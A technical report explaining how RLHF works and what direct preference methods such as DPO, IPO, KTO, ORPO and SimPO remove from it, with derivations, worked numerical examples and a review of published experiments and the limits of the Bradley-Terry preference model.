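# Direct preference optimisation methods: what DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO remove from RLHF and what they assume

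## How RLHF works and which parts the direct methods remove

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses get high scores from that network. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained with versions of the same method.

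From 2023 onwards, researchers published shorter procedures that update the language model directly from the comparisons, without the separate network. The best known of these direct methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) followed within about a year. They do not all remove the same parts of RLHF, and understanding the differences requires knowing the full pipeline.

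### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over possible actions is called a "policy", and the policy in RLHF is the language model being trained.

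The pipeline usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to imitate example responses. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. But demonstrations are expensive, and qualities like tone or harmlessness often have no single correct answer to demonstrate. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this as the reason for asking people to compare responses instead, which they find much easier. Asking people to score responses does not work well either. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained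 scores.

The next stage collects preferences. The SFT model generates several responses to a prompt and a labeller ranks them. For about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Each pair consists of a preferred response $y_w$ ("winning") and a dispreferred response $y_l$ ("losing"). These labels are noisy, as the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

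To get from pairs to a score for a single response, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as an answer to $x$. The function $r$ gives each response a hidden score, called its reward, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The model assumes that one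 score per response can account for everyone's choices, which is a strong assumption.

The reward model is a network $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, that estimates this hidden score. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The loss falls as the network scores preferred responses further above dispreferred ones. In practice engineers take the SFT model, strip off its final layer, and put in one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. In a separate test on held-out labellers, their reward models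 predicted the choices correctly 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose data they had trained on. That sounds poor, but with labellers agreeing among themselves only 73% of the time there was not much room to do better.

### Maximising the reward with PPO

The last stage trains the policy to earn high rewards without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

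Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy generates the responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after SFT. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as the reference model does, the penalty subtracts about $2.3\beta$ from that response's reward.

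The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on a limited range of text. If the policy moves far outside that range, a high score is no longer a reliable sign of quality, and the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep their models coherent and on topic, and warned that optimising a sentiment score without it would produce incoherent text.

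Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly because choosing a token is a discrete step. The usual tool is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). One round of PPO in RLHF works as follows.

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
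2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the KL penalty comes off token by token.
3. A value network estimates, at each point in a response, how much reward is still to come. Comparing this with the reward that did come gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse than expected that choice was.
4. The policy makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less so, within a clip. With the clip at 0.2, a setting that Schulman and colleagues suggest, raising a good token's probability more than 20% above its value at sampling time earns nothing extra.

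Then the updated policy generates a new batch. Clipping greatly improved performance when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, they got 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. The clip limits the size of a single update, whereas the KL term limits total drift from the reference model over the whole run.

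This arrangement involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The policy and the value network are trained at the same time. Generating text inside the training loop adds computation, and the runs that Ziegler and colleagues describe used 2 million sampled responses each. The procedure also needs tuning. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with identical $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a target divergence. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public benchmarks during RLHF and countered this by mixing in updates on pretraining data, which added another coefficient to set. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes the whole procedure as "complex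 and often unstable".

RLHF still worked well enough that labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Offline and online data

Offline data are fixed before training begins, while online data are sampled from the current policy and labelled during training. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two using human labels. In the online runs, they kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times; in the offline runs, they used only comparisons of the original model's outputs. On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time. Online collection made almost no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a text with positive sentiment or with vivid description.

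Both arms of that experiment used PPO, however, so even the "offline" policy was generating new responses for the reward model to score. A reward model can score new responses during training without further human labelling. In their basic form, DPO and its relatives remove this step and learn only from existing responses.

### What each direct method leaves out

DPO removes the reward model, the value network and the sampling. It replaces the reward $r_\phi$ with $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, and trains the policy directly with a loss of the same form as the reward model's. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe RLHF as resting on two approximations, that scores for single responses can replace pairwise preferences and that a reward model stays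 accurate on text the policy newly generates. They say DPO avoids the second approximation but still relies on the first. Their own method, IPO, has the same components as DPO but uses a different loss.

The remaining methods remove other parts. *KTO* (2024) replaces pairs with single responses labelled good or bad. *ORPO* (2024) drops the reference model and merges preference training into SFT. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also drops the reference model, and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. The table lists what each method requires. "Usual" means that practitioners normally include a part, although the loss works without it.

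| Method | Separate reward model | Reference model | Separate SFT stage | Paired data | Sampling during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | Yes | Yes | Usual | Yes, for the reward model | Yes |
| DPO | No | Yes | Usual | Yes | No |
| IPO | No | Yes | Usual | Yes | No |
| KTO | No | Yes | Usual | No | No |
| ORPO | No | No | No, the loss includes an SFT term | Yes | No |
| SimPO | No | No | Usual | Yes | No |

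Several of these entries are less clear-cut than they look, including the one for the reference model. DPO's loss needs the reference model's log-probabilities on the training pairs, but these can all be computed in one pass before training because neither the pairs nor the reference model change. Lambert, in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that storing them in advance halves peak memory compared with running both models side by side. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving from having no reference model at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model of 70 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues found that, on an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO used only about 10% less memory per GPU than a plain DPO implementation and took about 20% less time. The memory saving they measured is probably well below half because training also has to hold data such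 as gradients and optimiser state, which a frozen reference model does not need. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by computing the reference pass separately, but say that this is not standard practice.

Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as DPO's reference whenever they have it. For public preference data whose original model is unavailable, they train a substitute on the preferred responses alone, which is also a form of SFT. ORPO's advertised advantage is that it can start from a pretrained model, but Meng and colleagues got better results when they started it from an SFT checkpoint.

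The "No" for a separate reward model applies only to the loss, because the training data can still depend on one. In one of their two set-ups, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them with PairRM, a separate ranking model, and kept the best and the worst as a pair. Every method they trained on those pairs, including DPO and SimPO, therefore learned from PairRM's rankings. They generated the pairs once, before training, so the data were still offline, but the responses were much closer to the policy's own output than those in a public dataset.

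### Scoring chat models

Most published comparisons of these methods use another language model to evaluate responses, because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Three benchmarks are common, and this report describes the versions that Meng and colleagues used in 2024.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each question with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the tested model's win rate. Arena-Hard works the same way on 500 technical problems, with an older GPT-4 as the baseline. MT-Bench has 80 questions and no baseline, so the judge model marks each answer from 1 to 10.

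Judge models tend to favour long answers, so a training method can raise its win rate by making the policy wordier. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which can reverse a ranking. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues measured a raw win rate of 28.8% for CPO, another direct method without a reference model, and 24.9% for DPO. With length control, CPO fell to 23.8% and DPO rose to 26.8%. On Arena-Hard, which they ran without length control, CPO beat SimPO by 22.6% to 21.0%. CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and they suspect that this helped.

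MT-Bench has a different weakness, as it barely separates the methods. GPT-4 Turbo gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average score of 6.9 before this training, and between 6.7 and 7.0 after training with each of nine direct methods. The length-controlled win rates of the same trained models ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%. A lead of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence for any method.

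## DPO: replacing the reward model with the policy itself

RLHF trains a reward model and then searches for a policy that scores well on it. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on an exact formula that gives the best policy for any reward, given a reference model and $\beta$. Inverting the formula gives a reward for any policy. DPO fits this reward to the human comparisons with the same loss that trains an ordinary reward model, and fitting the reward changes the policy directly.

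### The best policy for a given reward

The derivation starts from the objective that PPO maximises. For a single prompt $x$, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $r$ can be any reward function and $\pi$ any distribution over responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ brings everything into one logarithm:

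$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. The only obstacle is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses do not add up to 1. They add up to

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

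which is the partition function. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so we only need to minimise the KL divergence. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

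The formula is older than DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives each response a probability equal to its reference probability times $e^r$, divided by the sum of these products, $Z = 2.793$.

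| Response | Reference probability | Reward | $e^{r}$ | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

C goes from the least likely response to the most likely, but A still has 18% of the probability. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, for a net score of 0.39, which is worse than the unchanged reference model's 0.70. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, for a net score of 1.03.

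Response B's reward is above the average under the reference model, yet its probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292. A response becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 1.027 here. The optimal probability of C also depends strongly on $\beta$. It rises to 0.80 with $\beta = 0.5$, but only to 0.26 with $\beta = 5$, which is close to its starting value.

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation.

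### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The intractable sum is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels:

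$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the example, the log-ratios of the optimal policy to the reference model are −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. Each is 1.027 below the true reward, so the gaps from A to B and from B to C are still exactly 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers C to A is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, whether calculated from the log-ratios or the true rewards.

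The optimal policy is unknown in practice, so DPO puts the policy being trained in its place. Each log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, then becomes the policy's implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one is the margin. DPO looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which gives the DPO loss:

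$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$.

The loss for each pair depends on four log-probabilities, those of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. The policy normally begins as a copy of the reference model, so all implicit rewards start at zero and the loss on every pair starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

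Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the policy to change the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. For two responses of 100 tokens each, changing the probability of each token by about 10% is enough.

The DPO loss has no KL term and keeps only the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, which multiplies the log-ratios. When $\beta$ is high, a small movement away from the reference model produces a large margin, so moving further reduces the loss only slightly. In *Lecture 6* of an online RLHF course, Lambert describes the final KL distance in DPO as static because the dataset and $\beta$ determine it in advance. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, applies the penalty to fresh samples throughout training.

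The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues give a version of the loss for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings, but practitioners rarely use this version.

### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

The implicit reward in the example differed from the true reward by 1.027 for every response. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a discrepancy of this kind does no harm. They define two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt:

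$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

For the three responses above, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (5, 6, 7) and (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) are all equivalent. Equivalent rewards predict the same human choices, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ for every response and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. We can't tell from preference data which reward in a class is the true one, but we don't need to know that to find the best policy.

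Every such class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, provided $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero (Theorem 1 of their paper). To prove this, we subtract $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ in the class. The result is still in the same class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt, and the rearranged formula shows that the result equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Each class has exactly one reward of this form, the one whose partition function is 1. In the example, (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) satisfies this condition, whereas (5, 6, 7) has a partition function of about 415.

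DPO can therefore represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows, even though it restricts the form of the reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the preferences, and engineers often set this constant in an ordinary reward model by shifting the average reward to zero. DPO instead uses the one constant for each prompt that makes it possible to find the optimal policy without a search.

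Rafailov and colleagues also use this result to explain why PPO can be unstable. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the best policy, but it changes how noisy PPO's gradient estimates are. If every response to a prompt scores around 100, the policy gets a strong push towards whichever ones it samples, and this averages out only over many samples. PPO therefore needs a baseline to subtract, usually from a value network, which is difficult to train. Some earlier implementations subtracted the score of a human-written response instead. DPO's implicit reward needs no baseline. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate it as the cause of the instability.

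The theorem assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then yields the closest reward the network can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds a condition on the quality of the reference model.

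### Rewards for single tokens

The derivation treats a whole response as a single choice, although a language model chooses one token at a time. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum as well:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss by treating each token as a separate decision, and proves a token-level version of Theorem 1. More rewards are equivalent at this level, because the same total reward can be divided among the tokens in different ways without changing the preferences or the optimal policy.

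Preference labels only show which whole response was better, so it would be useful if DPO could credit the right parts of a response. As a rough test, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained the open 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on the TL;DR summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two mistakes, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards changed at both mistakes and hardly anywhere else. This is encouraging, but they present it as a qualitative observation on a few examples and do not measure how often it happens.

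They also used the trained policy's probabilities to search for better responses. Beam search keeps several partial responses, called beams, at each step and extends the most probable ones. For an optimal policy, searching for probable text is equivalent to searching for a high reward after the KL penalty. With five beams, win rates on 256 test prompts were 10–15% higher than with one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell.

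Implicit rewards have one property that surprises people who watch them during training. Averaged over responses from the reference model, they equal

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy moves. In the three-response example, the average at the optimum is −0.33. A falling average is therefore no sign of a fault, even though it can include falling rewards for preferred responses.

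### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, the second bracket sets a direction that favours the preferred response and penalises the dispreferred one. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ gives the pair a weight between 0 and 1.

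When training starts, the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. At a margin of 2, the weight is $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. At a margin of $-2$, where the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round, the weight is 0.88, about seven times as much. Training therefore shifts towards the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

The weight also determines where training stops when people disagree. Suppose 100 people compare responses C and A from the example and 88 choose C. The 88 pairs in favour of C push the margin up, and the other 12 push it down. At a margin of 2, the upward pairs each have a weight of 0.12 and the downward pairs 0.88. Since 88 × 0.12 equals 12 × 0.88, the pushes cancel and the margin stays at 2, which is the true difference in reward. With equal weights, the 88 would always outweigh the 12, and training would keep lowering the probability of A without limit.

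The reference model appears in the gradient only through this weight. Its log-probabilities are constants, so differentiating the loss removes them from the gradient's direction. Removing the weight would therefore also remove the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without the weight can make the model degenerate. Their evidence is from unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model they trained this way repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities, which fits the arithmetic above. But the experiment supports the weight less strongly than the mathematical argument does, because the baseline also had an adjustable coefficient on the lowering term, and they show two sample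 outputs from it instead of a run of DPO with only the weight removed.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023. The most controlled was continuing IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 opening phrases, and formed all six possible pairs from each set. They used a sentiment classifier to label the better continuation in each pair. Because the classifier also defined the true reward, they could measure exactly each policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model.

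The experiment comprised 22 training runs across the methods, with $\beta$ varied from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL from 3 to 12 for PPO. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat even the PPO runs that used the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. An inaccurate reward model can't explain that gap, so PPO must have been optimising the objective poorly. This is good evidence that DPO optimises well on a small, clean problem, though the labels were more consistent than human ones would be, because the continuation with the higher classifier score was always labelled as preferred.

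The second task was TL;DR summarisation with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, DPO's win rate fell less than PPO's, which could drop to the level of the base model. The researchers had barely tuned $\beta$, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

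Volunteers, mostly Stanford students, also compared summaries from three policies with those from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same match-ups using two prompts, one of which also asked for conciseness.

| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgments | Win rate, humans | Win rate, GPT-4 with the concise prompt | Win rate, GPT-4 with the simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
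| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The 58% for DPO is a modest lead. If all 272 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 64%. It should be somewhat wider because most pairs had two judges. The two judges agreed only 65% of the time. GPT-4 favoured DPO with one prompt and PPO with the other. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because it matched the human judgments better.

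The row for the SFT model shows that people preferred its summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from an even split with only 122 judgments. This PPO policy may not have been much better than the SFT model it started from, which would make it a weak baseline for DPO.

To test the policies on unfamiliar text, the researchers had both summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, with no further training. In GPT-4's comparisons, DPO's summaries beat the dataset's own 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25. PPO's won 26% and 23% of the time, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts. The researchers call this initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO.

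The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base version of Pythia 2.8B, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 instead. This method samples 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. DPO performed as well as best-of-128 or better, and among the methods that needed little enough compute for normal use, it was the only one that improved on the dataset's preferred responses.

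Best-of-128 is a reasonable substitute for PPO, since it optimises the same reward and its performance had levelled off by 128 samples, but DPO remains untested against PPO itself on dialogue. Some of the preferred responses in the dataset were also weak baselines. One gave 11 as the answer to 7 plus 2, and GPT-4 judged it better than DPO's response, which gave the right answer and then rambled about an invented method of arithmetic.

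The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues listed larger models as future work. They also noticed a slight decline in DPO's dialogue performance late in training and wondered whether it was over-optimisation. According to Lambert, people did not find data and settings that made DPO work well until about autumn 2023. In his book, he singles out surprisingly low learning rates. Developers have since used DPO on much larger models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, but in later controlled comparisons it performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning.

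## The assumption about human preferences, and IPO's alternative

DPO can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows, but people's actual choices often fall outside that model. It makes four assumptions:

- Each response to a prompt has a single score.
- Preferences are transitive, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.
- The logistic function, called the link, converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference.
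- All annotators share the same scores.

### Where Bradley-Terry fails

Suppose three annotators rank three responses. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. DPO then leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model.

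Each annotator in this example has transitive preferences, but pooling them creates a cycle. One person's choices can also form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

Disagreement among annotators causes trouble even with two responses. If 60% of annotators choose a detailed answer over a brief one nine times out of ten, and the other 40% choose the brief one just as often, the detailed answer wins 58% of all comparisons. The fitted score gap is then 0.32, but the true gap is 2.2 for the first group and −2.2 for the second, so the fitted gap describes neither group. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy produces the detailed answer 96% of the time, and the minority gets the brief answer it prefers only 4% of the time.

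The pooled labels look exactly as they would if everyone had a mild preference for detail. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the types of annotator behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Some researchers multiply the score gap by a reliability parameter for each annotator. This helps with careless annotators, but a positive multiplier cannot represent people with opposite preferences. Others fit separate scores for individuals or subgroups. Liu and colleagues argue that the harder problem is deciding what to estimate, since an average score, a subgroup's score and a compromise between groups can each lead to a different policy.

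The logistic link is a stronger restriction than transitivity. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds (9 × 9 = 81 to 1) and predicts that they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If the real figure is also 90%, the preferences are transitive but no scores fit them exactly. With equal numbers of each pair, the best fit predicts 84% for A over B and for B over C, and 96% for A over C. If the data contain hardly any comparisons of A with C, the predictions are closer to 90%, 90% and 98.8%. So when the model is wrong, the scores depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

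Bradley-Terry also has no outcome for a tie. Two equally good responses get a fitted gap close to zero when the pair has many labels. When it has only one, the data records one response as the winner and doesn't show that the choice was random.

RLHF shares all of these problems, because its reward model uses the same formula. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested algorithms that assumed a logistic link on simulated control tasks where the true link was linear. The mismatch reduced the performance of both an online version of DPO and PPO with a learned reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the true preferences are, the best policy under the DPO loss is also the best RLHF policy for the reward model that best fits the data. The proof requires that such a reward model exists, which may not be the case when some preferences are certain.

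### Certain preferences and infinite rewards

If every annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, Bradley-Terry can match the data only with an infinite gap between the scores of the two responses. In DPO the gap is $\beta$ times a difference of log-ratios, which becomes infinite only when the policy gives $y_l$ a probability of zero. This is true for every value of $\beta$, so the coefficient meant to keep the policy near the reference model no longer affects where training ends up.

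The weights in DPO's gradient lead to the same conclusion. When the vote is divided, the gradients from opposing labels cancel at a finite margin, but when it is 100 to 0, there is no opposing gradient, so the margin keeps growing, though ever more slowly.

Real unanimity may be rare, but preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Collecting a few more labels only partly solves this. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels will still all agree 52% of the time.

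Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on toy problems without a language model. In the simplest, the data were three comparisons in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. DPO converged to always choosing A at every strength of regularisation they tried. In a larger example, they drew 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 equally good responses, so the ideal policy was the uniform reference policy. Each response appeared about twice on average, so by chance around 230 should have lost all their comparisons, and about as many should have won all of theirs. DPO concentrated probability on a few responses that had won by chance and pushed some losers to a probability of about $e^{-57}$. Raising $\beta$ made little difference.

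In standard RLHF, the optimal reward gap on such data is also infinite, but the reward model usually doesn't reach it because engineers regularise the model. The gap stays finite, so the KL penalty works as intended. If the gap is 5, for example, the best policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by 148 with $\beta = 1$, but only by 2.7 with $\beta = 5$. An underfitted reward model therefore protects the policy, and DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues offer this to explain why RLHF may be more robust in practice, but they ran no RLHF experiments to test it.

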